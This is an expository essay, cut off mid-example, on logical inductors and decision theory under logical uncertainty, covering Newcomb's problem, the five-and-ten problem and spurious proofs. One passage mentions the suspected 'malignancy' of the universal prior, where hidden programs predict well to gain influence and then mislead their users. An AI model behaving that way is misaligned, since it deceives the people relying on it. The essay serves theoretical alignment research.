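# Logical inductors as a source of expected utilities, and the problem of evaluating actions under logical uncertainty

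## Logical uncertainty, logical inductors and expected utility

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what computer programs will output, before anyone has proved or refuted them. It revises those probabilities day by day, as proofs come in and it has more time to compute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined the notion in *Logical Induction* (2016) and gave an algorithm that meets the definition.

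An agent that has to act before it has settled the relevant mathematical questions could use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option, then choose the best one. This works fairly well when the open questions are unrelated to the agent's choice. But if the agent is itself a program, its output is one of the mathematical facts to which the inductor assigns a probability. The resulting problem belongs partly to decision theory and partly to agent foundations, the study of what something needs, in principle, to reason and act well.

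### Two ways of not knowing an output

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know its output. If the output depends on an input set by a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is empirical. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, and she has never worked that out, her uncertainty is logical. She could find the digit by reasoning alone, but not how the coin landed. In practice, people are usually unsure both how the world is and what that would imply.

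Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but its laws rule out uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since A cannot be true without B. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from arithmetic alone, so "1+1=2" implies it, as does every other sentence. Anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must then be equally certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. The same is true of any sentence that arithmetic decides, so every theorem has probability 1 from the start, however long its proof. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

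An obvious fix is to enforce the law only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano, among others, worked out versions of this. But it doesn't address the harder problem of what the probabilities should be before the proof. If one person puts 10% on the digit being a 7 and another puts 95% on it, and neither has done any calculation, the first seems to be reasoning better. A theory of logical uncertainty should be able to explain why.

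The usual argument for the laws of probability appeals to betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the odds a person quotes, which together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's odds don't allow a Dutch book. This standard is far too demanding for logical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the reason, which is that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Someone who has looked up the 87,653rd digit can take money from anybody who quotes 10% on it, and only someone who knows all of mathematics is safe from all such bookies. The paper keeps the betting test but requires a reasoner's odds to hold out only against betting strategies that a computer could produce in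 a reasonable time.

### The logical induction criterion

Time runs in days, numbered from 1. Each day a *deductive process* publishes a finite list of sentences that includes everything on the earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. This process eventually lists every theorem, but some may take an extremely long time to appear, and the reasoner's job is to have sensible opinions about them well before then.

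Those opinions take the form of prices. On day n the reasoner issues a table, P_n, which gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. If P_n(φ) = 0.10, anyone may buy shares in φ from the reasoner that day, or sell them to it, at 10 cents each. A share pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The price in dollars is also the reasoner's probability for φ.

A *trader* is the weakened bookie. Every day it places an order to buy some shares and sell others, in quantities that may depend on all prices so far, including that day's. Buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents, so the trader then holds −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every order is worth exactly zero at the market's prices when the trader places it, so a trader profits only if the deductive process later shows that the prices were wrong. One simple trader buys whichever of φ and "not not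 φ" is cheaper and sells the other. It will profit for as long as the reasoner fails to notice that the two are equivalent.

A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to write its order for day n grows at most polynomially in n. The quantities in its order must also vary continuously with the prices. Continuity is needed because sentences can be about the market's own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". At a price of 40 cents, χ is true and a trader profits by buying it; at 60 cents, χ is false and a trader profits by selling it. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would have no stable price. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there. Given a long sequence of sentences like χ, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices for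 them tend to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents the next price will fall on.

On any given day many sentences are still open, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "world" that the published list still allows. A world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. It may still be inconsistent in deeper ways, because the proofs that would reveal this may not have arrived yet. A trader beats the market, or *exploits* it, if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds allowed on those days, is bounded below but not above.

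Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader could lose the 50 cents it has paid for each share. Afterwards, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, and the trader makes 50 cents a day without end. Its net worth is therefore bounded below but not above. Requiring a lower bound excludes traders that get rich in some worlds by running up unlimited debts in others. A trader can also profit without waiting for its shares to pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all, and the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ". The shares are now worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, even if arithmetic never decides either sentence.

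A market is a *logical inductor* over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This condition is called the logical induction criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market meets it.

To set prices on day n, the algorithm pools the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders into one trading firm. Each trader enters the pool once for every possible budget, and the algorithm shrinks its orders whenever they could lose more than that budget allows. Traders further down the list, and copies with larger budgets, carry less weight. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. To show that such prices exist, consider an adjustment that adds to each trial price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts off the result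 at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at a dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, so it cannot profit in any world. A brute-force search finds fractions close enough to these prices to limit the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^−n dollars, for a total of at most a dollar over all time. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so this limit on the firm's gains means that no efficient trader can.

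The results about logical inductors mostly concern sequences of sentences, so a single digit of pi is not enough. Let φ_n state that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the digit's position growing so fast in n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. (Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which outgrows anything an efficient algorithm could keep up with.) The sentence itself is quick to write down. Roughly one in ten of these sentences is true. If the market kept pricing them at 7 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to decide the sentence, then buy the next, paying 7 cents each time and getting back 10 on average. It would keep little at risk, and its winnings would grow for ever. If the price stayed at 13 cents, it would sell instead. So the price has to approach 10 cents, and P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.10. By a similar argument, the prices of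 the ten sentences giving the digit's possible values come to add up to about a dollar, long before anyone knows which one is true.

The result assumes that the digits of pi look random to the inductor, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite sequence of digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. This assumption is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The price of 10 cents is also temporary, because once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim that it is 7 goes to 0 or 1.

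A more serious limitation for anyone who wants to act on these prices is that the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to 0 on day 23, so an agent that must decide on that day has no guarantee. They also acknowledge that the algorithm wastes computing resources and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about, and they describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Below, it serves as a precise model of a reasoner that is good at mathematics without knowing all of it.

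### What an act is worth

To get from probabilities to a choice, decision theory attaches to each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by probability. If act A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂ and so on, then

EU(A) = U(O₁)·P(S₁) + U(O₂)·P(S₂) + …

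and the agent should take the act with the highest total. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 5 cents that pays a dollar if some very far digit of pi is a 7. With a price of 10 cents on that sentence, and utility measured in money, buying has an expected utility of plus 5 cents and declining has zero. The agent buys. Whether it buys makes no difference to pi, and neither the buying nor the declining is a clue to the digit.

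Often the states do depend on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has, while failing is worth −2 and −8 respectively. She notices that not studying is better whether she passes or fails, but she ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass. If she thinks she would pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise, then the expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

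So the probability of each state has to be its probability *supposing that the agent does A*. There are two ways to suppose something, and decision theorists disagree about which one belongs in the formula. Evidential decision theory treats the act as information and uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how likely S is given that A happens. Causal decision theory uses how likely S would be if the agent were to do A, counting only what the act would bring about. The textbook illustrates the difference with Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. If we learned that Germany did have them in 1944, we would conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since he plainly never did. But if we consider what would have happened had the attempt succeeded, the likely result is that he would have used them.

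*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a standard way to make the causal version exact, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, cuts every arrow that leads into the agent's act, sets the act directly, and works out the consequences. The act's direct and indirect causes keep their original probabilities.

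Both methods give the same answer for the student, but they give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000, and a blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the blue box alone or take both. The night before, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in the blue box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

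| | Million in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the prediction matches its choice, whichever way it chooses. On the evidential method, taking only the blue box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. With these sums, the evidential method favours the single box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. On the causal method, the choice cannot alter what is already in the boxes. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth £1,000,000q and taking both is worth £1,000,000q + £1,000, which is £1,000 more whatever q is.

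Philosophers have argued over this for half a century without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that this doesn't show that taking one box makes people richer, just as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that expensive tickets make people rich. They also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the blue one is full or empty, and it seems odd to go against advice the agent can already predict.

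Part of the dispute is about how much an agent knows about itself. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to forbid smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the gene. Defenders of the theory reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the agent can already feel the craving. Once it has taken the craving into account, smoking gives it no further evidence about the gene, so the theory permits smoking after all. An evidential verdict can therefore change with what the agent knows about its own workings, even if nothing outside the agent changes.

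In Newcomb's problem the predictor works from a scan of the agent's brain, so the choice and the contents of the box have a common cause. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a case in which the link is logical. Two identical deterministic programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program affects the other, so the causal method holds the opponent's probability of cooperating fixed at some p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the program defects. Many decision theorists accept that verdict. But both outputs come from the same computation, so it is logically impossible for one program to cooperate while the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein think the causal method goes wrong here because it ignores such constraints.

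The same point applies to a program with no twin. Its action is a fact about a computation, like the 87,653rd digit of pi. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the choice of an agent that is part of the world it acts on as "just another fact about the environment". By the argument about 1+1=2, an ordinary Bayesian agent that knew its own source code would have to be certain of its action before it began to deliberate. A logical inductor can instead assign a probability of 30% to "this program takes both boxes" while the program is still running, so the agent still has something to deliberate about and the formulas have the probabilities they require.

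Those numbers are harder to interpret than the 10 cents on a digit. A deterministic program will take exactly one of the actions open to it, so supposing that it takes another means supposing something mathematically false. Neither the evidential nor the causal recipe was designed for that. The problem did not arise with the 5-cent ticket, because the uncertainty was about pi and the choice was about the ticket. This leaves open what number an agent should maximise when its own action is also an unproved mathematical fact.

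## Conditioning on one's own action: the five-and-ten problem

The evidential recipe from Newcomb's problem carries over to a logical inductor with hardly any change. Let A_n be the output of the agent's own program on day n, and let U_n be the utility that results, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each available action a, the agent looks up the utility that the inductor expects given that A_n = a, and it takes the action with the highest figure. In symbols, it maximises

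E_n(U_n | A_n = a).

Here E_n(X) is the inductor's expected value for a quantity X on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compute it by averaging the day's prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". If the inductor assigns probability 1 to X = 0.5, about half of those sentences have price 1 and the rest have price 0, so the average is near 0.5. The conditional version uses conditional probabilities in place of the prices.

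With this rule, the agent's designer does not have to draw a causal diagram or find every copy of the agent's program, because the inductor can learn any dependable link between A_n and the rest of the world. But the agent takes only one action a day, so the condition "A_n = a" is false for every other action. The rule is therefore only as good as the inductor's conditional probabilities on false conditions.

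### Conditional prices and conditional contracts

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. This formula can fail for a logical inductor's prices in two ways. The prices may not yet reflect how "and" behaves for these particular sentences, so "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. The price of ψ might also be 0, which would make the ratio undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues handle both cases by defining P_n(φ | ψ) as the usual ratio if "φ and ψ" has a lower price than ψ, and as 1 otherwise. They admit that the value 1 is nonstandard when ψ has price 0. They chose it for convenience, and suggest as a justification the logical principle that a contradiction implies everything.

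Under this convention, an agent that conditions on its own actions can favour an action that the market gives no chance of happening. Suppose that "A_n = 10" has a price of exactly 0. No conjunction can have a lower price, so every sentence has conditional probability 1, including both "U_n > 0.9" and "U_n < 0.1". The average over the thresholds is then 1, the highest utility possible. This effect depends on whether the agent's goal is written as a utility or a loss, so it is not really optimism. An agent that minimised its expected loss, 1 − U_n, would have the same goal, but the convention would set its expected loss at 1 and steer it away from the action.

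If the agent kept taking actions whose sentences were priced at 0, a trader could buy those sentences for nothing and collect a dollar each time, so exact zeros are not the lasting problem. An action with a tiny but positive price is harder to handle, because the probabilities conditional on it are ratios of two tiny numbers.

A conditional probability is also the price of a bet. A *conditional contract* on φ given ψ is a bet on φ that is refunded in full if ψ is false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. Suppose ψ costs 20 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 5 cents, so that the conditional probability is 0.25. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 5 cents and sells a quarter of a share of ψ, also for 5 cents, so the package costs nothing. If ψ is false, both parts are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader owes 25 cents on the quarter share it sold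 and collects a dollar if φ is also true, which is the same result as buying φ at 25 cents. Contracts on a quantity such as U_n work the same way, with one package for each threshold.

Garrabrant and colleagues use these packages to prove that, for any fixed sentence ψ, the conditional prices P_n(φ | ψ) form a logical inductor for the theory that adds ψ to the original axioms. The conditions may also accumulate, with ψ_1 on day 1, "ψ_1 and ψ_2" on day 2 and so on, if an efficient program can list them. One could even start with an inductor over an empty theory and get one for arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic.

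This theorem doesn't cover the agent's rule. On day n the agent conditions only on "A_n = 10", and the next day it replaces that condition with a new one. To use the theorem, one would have to combine the conditions into "the agent takes 10 on day 1, and on day 2, and on day 3…", which is false as soon as the agent takes 5 once. The theorem still holds in that case, but it isn't useful. A contradictory theory eventually leaves no possible worlds in which to count a trader's winnings, so no trader exploits the conditional market, whatever its prices are.

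The proof for consistent conditions also depends on their joint price staying above some fixed positive number, so that the divisor in the conditional price cannot approach 0. A new false condition each day has no such lower bound. If the agent takes 5 every day, the inductor learns the pattern, and the price of "A_n = 10" tends to 0.

### A trader that never has to pay

The standard test for the rule is a choice that should be trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes how the agent can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the 5. Because it knows that it always takes the most money, it concludes under that supposition that 5 dollars must be more than 10, so it takes the 5.

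Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, turned the problem into an exact example for inductors. The utility is U_n = A_n/10, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent's program is

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

The agent takes 10 even if the two actions tie. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent still ends up taking 5, so the result we would like to prove, that it ends up taking 10 with every logical inductor, is false.

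He starts from the usual construction and gives one trader most of the money at the outset. The logical induction criterion permits this, since it does not fix how much each trader starts with. The rich trader buys and sells conditional contracts on U_n given A_n = 5 to hold their price near 0.5, and sells contracts on U_n given A_n = 10 until their price is near 0. The other traders are too poor to move either price much.

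The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes 5. Suppose, to make the accounts concrete, that the second price is 1 cent.

| Contract | Price | If the agent takes 5 | If the agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_n given A_n = 5 | $0.50 | Pays $0.50, so nobody gains or loses | Refund |
| U_n given A_n = 10 | $0.01 | Refund | Pays $1.00, so the seller loses $0.99 |

The rich trader is badly wrong about taking 10 and would lose heavily in the last column, where the agent takes 10. But the agent bases its estimates on these prices, so it takes 5 and that case never occurs. A trader who knew better and bought contracts on 10 at a cent apiece only gets its money back. The next day everyone has the same money as before, the rich trader makes the same trades, and the agent takes 5 again.

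Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process reveals A_n and U_n by day n+1, so the contracts settle before the rich trader needs its money again. If the deductive process takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a sequence of days spaced far enough apart. Garrabrant's sketch leaves out a further requirement created by the convention about zero prices. If the price of "A_n = 10" were ever exactly zero, the estimate for 10 would jump to 1 and the agent would take it. The rich trader therefore also has to keep that price slightly above zero by buying some shares in a false sentence. It can keep the total cost bounded by letting the price shrink quickly enough from day to day.

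In this market, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the agent will take 5, and it correctly expects a utility of about 0.5. Its only wrong estimate is the utility of taking 10, which the agent doesn't do. More computation won't correct this estimate, because the deductive process never publishes a theorem that makes a trader lose money on it. The rich trader needn't be malicious. One that was sincerely mistaken would be just as safe from losses if it had enough money to deter the agent from taking 10.

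A commenter on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*, responded that people take the 10 without any difficulty. Demski replied that a person who knows she will take the 10 may well have absurd ideas about what would follow if she took the 5, for instance that she would have to be blind. These ideas do her no harm, since she takes the 10 anyway. A formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it will, and have absurd ideas about what would follow if it took the 10. Demski thought it was hard to imagine a human in that state, but easy to produce it when writing down an agent that reasons about itself in the same way as it reasons about the rest of the world.

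### The same mistake by proof

The problem is older than logical inductors and first came up for agents that use no probabilities and act on what they can prove. In a simple example from Demski and Garrabrant, the universe is a program that returns 10 if the agent takes 10 and 5 if it takes 5. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5 the universe returns x, and if I take 10 it returns y", with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. There seems to be no such proof, since taking 10 returns more.

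Such a proof does exist. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 the universe returns 5, and if the agent takes 10 the universe returns 0". Suppose that P had a proof. The agent would find it and take 5, and the universe would return 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By this reasoning, the agent's own theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem (1955), a theory that can prove this can also prove P. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

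Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes 5 because it can prove that 10 would bring nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes 5. The rich trader plays the role of the spurious proof for an inductor. The proof-based agent always goes wrong if it searches long enough, whereas the inductor-based agent goes wrong with some logical inductors, and Garrabrant doesn't say how common those are.

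The agent in this example is somewhat rigged, since it takes 5 if it finds the proof it is looking for. A fairer version would accept any proof that compares the two actions, search short proofs first, and take whichever action the proof showed to be better. It takes the 10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes more complicated. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the universe were an equivalent program whose behaviour was harder to work out, the agent would find a spurious proof first.

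A better-designed search avoids this problem. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent does this, that outcome follows". The procedure can fail badly when it evaluates some other program. Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low bring 3, 2 and 1, and that the program being evaluated always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not output Med, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3, since a false condition implies anything. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. The inductor's convention leads to the same mistake when an action has a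 price of exactly 0.

The procedure cannot make this mistake when it is choosing for itself, though. Suppose arithmetic proved that it would not take some action a. Arithmetic would then also prove that taking a leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop at a or at another action with a proof of that same outcome. It cannot stop at a, because the procedure would then take a, contradicting the first proof. It must therefore stop at another action, which really does lead to the best outcome. If arithmetic rules out no action in advance, every proof the search finds is genuine. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure looks for a way to get 10 before it considers anything worse, so it takes the 10.

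However, the procedure needs an oracle to determine which statements have proofs, and it works only if a proof of a good outcome exists. It also does not use probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version that maximised expected utility would have to condition on "the agent does a" when a has probability zero, which brings back the original difficulty.

### What proved facts can repair

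Part of this success can still carry over to inductors. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that ideal proof-based agents handle the problem, and suggested that the trouble lay in the approximation, not in what it approximates. Sam Eisenstat agreed about the example and proposed requiring the inductor to give probability 1 to everything already proved and to set prices that respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly.

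This works because "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof, straight from the definition of U_n. An ordinary logical inductor only has to bring the price of that sentence close to a dollar. Suppose that on some day "A_n = 10" is priced at a tenth of a cent, and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" at a hundredth of that. The price of the implication is then less than a tenth of a cent short of a dollar, but the conditional probability that U_n = 1, given that the agent takes 10, is only 1%. Eisenstat's repair removes this gap, so "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" have the same price, and the estimate for taking 10 is exactly 1, however unlikely the action is. If "A_n = 10" has a price of zero, the convention also gives 1, so the agent takes 10 in either case.

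Eisenstat did not think this removed the obstacle. He said the reason to use an inductor is to handle decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would lead to and must generalise from experience. For example, taking 10 might run a long program whose output sets the payoff, and the agent might have to choose before the program could finish. The agent could learn from earlier runs that these programs usually pay well, but only if it had taken 10 often enough to see some runs. No proof is available to correct a false estimate, so the rich trader again doesn't lose money on it. Eisenstat called the five-and-ten example "more of an illustration" of this harder problem, which he expected to need new ideas. This seems right. Solving five-and-ten with proofs would not show that the rule works in general, and an unrepaired inductor's failure on such an easy problem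 is not in itself the main worry.

### Doubt about the choice

Another common suggestion is that a real agent could never be certain of its own action, if only because its hardware might fail, so every condition "A_n = a" would have positive probability and the ratios would always be defined. To explain why this isn't enough, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits are probably damaged, and it ought to pay a large sum to be reset. The best action therefore looks bad for a reason unrelated to its consequences. Demski and Garrabrant add that doubt about the situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can find the usual spurious proof within that 95%.

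A commenter called Gurkenglas, replying to abramdemski and Garrabrant, proposed making the agent's choice itself uncertain. The agent outputs a probability p of taking 10, which may be very small but never 0, and looks for a proof of how its utility depends on p. Suppose it found the spurious proof that 5 brings 5 and 10 brings nothing. It would take 10 with the smallest probability allowed, ε, and the proof would imply an average utility of 5 − 5ε. The true average would be 5 + 5ε. The argument from Löb's theorem requires that finding the proof make its conclusion true, so it would fail here.

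Garrabrant answered that this agent does take 10 now and then, in addition to being in doubt about its action. Doubt without exploration would be worse, since nothing would justify it. Gurkenglas then made ε infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent would in practice never take 10. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin that runs the same program and faces the same choice. Both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the twins match, which makes a higher p look better. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes 5, which makes a higher p look worse. If it falls back on 5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take 5, and the circular reasoning returns outside the part of the agent that was supposed to stay in doubt. Gurkenglas objected that the twin has the same built-in doubt, so neither could prove that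 the other will certainly take 5.

That objection may save the proposal in this case, but Garrabrant's broader complaint still applies. The proposal singles out one computation as the agent's choice and treats it differently from everything else. A large part of what a theory of choice for such agents was supposed to do is determine which computations deserve that treatment.

### Whether the rich trader matters

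The remaining doubt about Garrabrant's example is that it depends on a very peculiar distribution of wealth. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether such a trader represents the basic difficulty or just one unlucky outcome. Eisenstat replied that it is hard to work out in detail how wealth moves inside a logical inductor, so researchers often have to reason about the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he called that a difficult question. He expected this partly because of the suspected "malignancy" of the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program. The concern is that some of those programs might predict well for a long time in order to gain influence, then mislead whoever relies on them.

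Eisenstat's worst-case argument shows that the logical induction criterion is too weak to guarantee that the agent takes 10. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to add something to the inductor or to the agent. Worst-case reasoning cannot show that a typical inductor would lead the agent to take 5, and Eisenstat did not claim that it could.

William_S suggested adding new traders to the inductor before each decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, in the hope that the rich trader would lose its wealth to them. Eisenstat saw no way for this to work. The rich trader's false claims are all in conditional contracts, which the market refunds whenever the agent doesn't take the action they are conditioned on. Raising the price of "A_n = 10" makes the action look more likely but doesn't make the agent take it, so the contracts are still refunded. The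 rich trader can lose money only if the agent takes 10 at least some of the time.

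## Estimates that already predict the choice

In the rich trader's market, by day n the inductor assigns a probability near 0 to the agent taking 10. An inductor can become this certain about the agent's choice no matter which traders are rich, because the agent's action on day n depends only on that day's prices. An inductor that predicts its own prices well therefore also predicts the action.

### The price of an action before and after the choice

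Suppose that on day 1,000 the agent can take 5, which brings a utility of 0.5, or take 10, which runs a long program that brings either 0.9 or nothing. On day 900 the program's two outcomes look equally likely, but by day 1,000 the inductor will have worked out which one it is. The agent will take 10 only if the program pays, so on day 900 "A_1000 = 10" costs about 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a price is already an average of the prices that the inductor expects later. If f(n) is some later day, then

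P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. The 50 cents is therefore a forecast of a price that will soon be near a dollar or near zero.

On day 1,000 the prices that decide the action are that day's own prices. The inductor could still fail to recognise them, because a sentence such as "P_n(φ_n) > 0.7" is a claim about a very long computation. The introspection theorem limits this failure. Let φ_n be a sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, and let a_n and b_n be bounds, which may depend on the day's prices. For any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to 0, there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

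- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

The theorem promises nothing about a price that lies within δ_n of a bound.

The agent's rule compares two conditional estimates instead of checking one price against bounds, but a similar argument applies. Suppose one estimate is clearly higher. As long as the other action still has a noticeable price, the day's prices determine the result of the comparison, and the inductor becomes nearly certain of that result. This pushes the price of the losing action toward 0. Once the deductive process has run the agent's program and published the action, the price settles permanently at 0 or a dollar.

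The table for day 1,000 is the best informed one the agent can consult before it acts, but it is poor for comparing the options. Suppose the program pays, so the agent takes 10 and the price of "A_1000 = 5" falls from 50 cents on day 900 to a tenth of a cent on day 1,000. The probability of an outcome given that the agent takes 5 is the price of the conjunction of the two, divided by the price of "A_1000 = 5". On day 900, an error of a hundredth of a cent in the conjunction's price moves this probability by 0.02 percentage points. On day 1,000, the same error moves it by 10 points, but a trader can gain only a hundredth of a cent per share by correcting it.

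A small remaining chance of an action can mislead even if all the probabilities are accurate. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a person who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. She decides to keep them open. If they close, it will most likely be by accident, so closing them has a high expected utility on both the evidential and the causal method. Schwarz concludes that "closing your eyes" is too broad a description to count as one of her options. A more specific description is less help to an agent that conditions on its own output, because "the agent compares the estimates and takes 5" is just as false on day 1,000 as "the agent takes 5", and its probability is no higher.

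Using the estimates from day 900 gives both actions reasonable values again, but it introduces a different bias. On that day, the expected utility given that the agent takes 10 is 0.9, because the agent will take 10 only if the program returns 0.9. Committing to run the program on day 900 yields only 0.45 on average, which is less than the 0.5 from taking 5. Anyone who fixed the choice that day by comparing these conditional estimates would take 10 and do worse. In the early estimate, the action is evidence of what the inductor will have learned by day 1,000. This follows from another result of Garrabrant and colleagues about how an inductor's current estimates relate to its later ones. Roughly, its current estimate of a quantity, conditional on its later estimate being above 0.7, equals the later estimate it expects in those cases.

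### An agent that defies its own forecast

Predicting a choice is harder if the chooser can see the prediction. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines a prediction machine and a man called Bob, who tries to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If researchers show Bob the prediction, either the machine is wrong despite having all the information it could need, or Bob fails to do the opposite even though he seems free to. Askell notes that Bob could also be his own prediction machine.

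A program can play Bob's part, with a logical inductor as the machine. Let

D_n = 10 if P_n("D_n = 10") < 1/2, and D_n = 5 otherwise.

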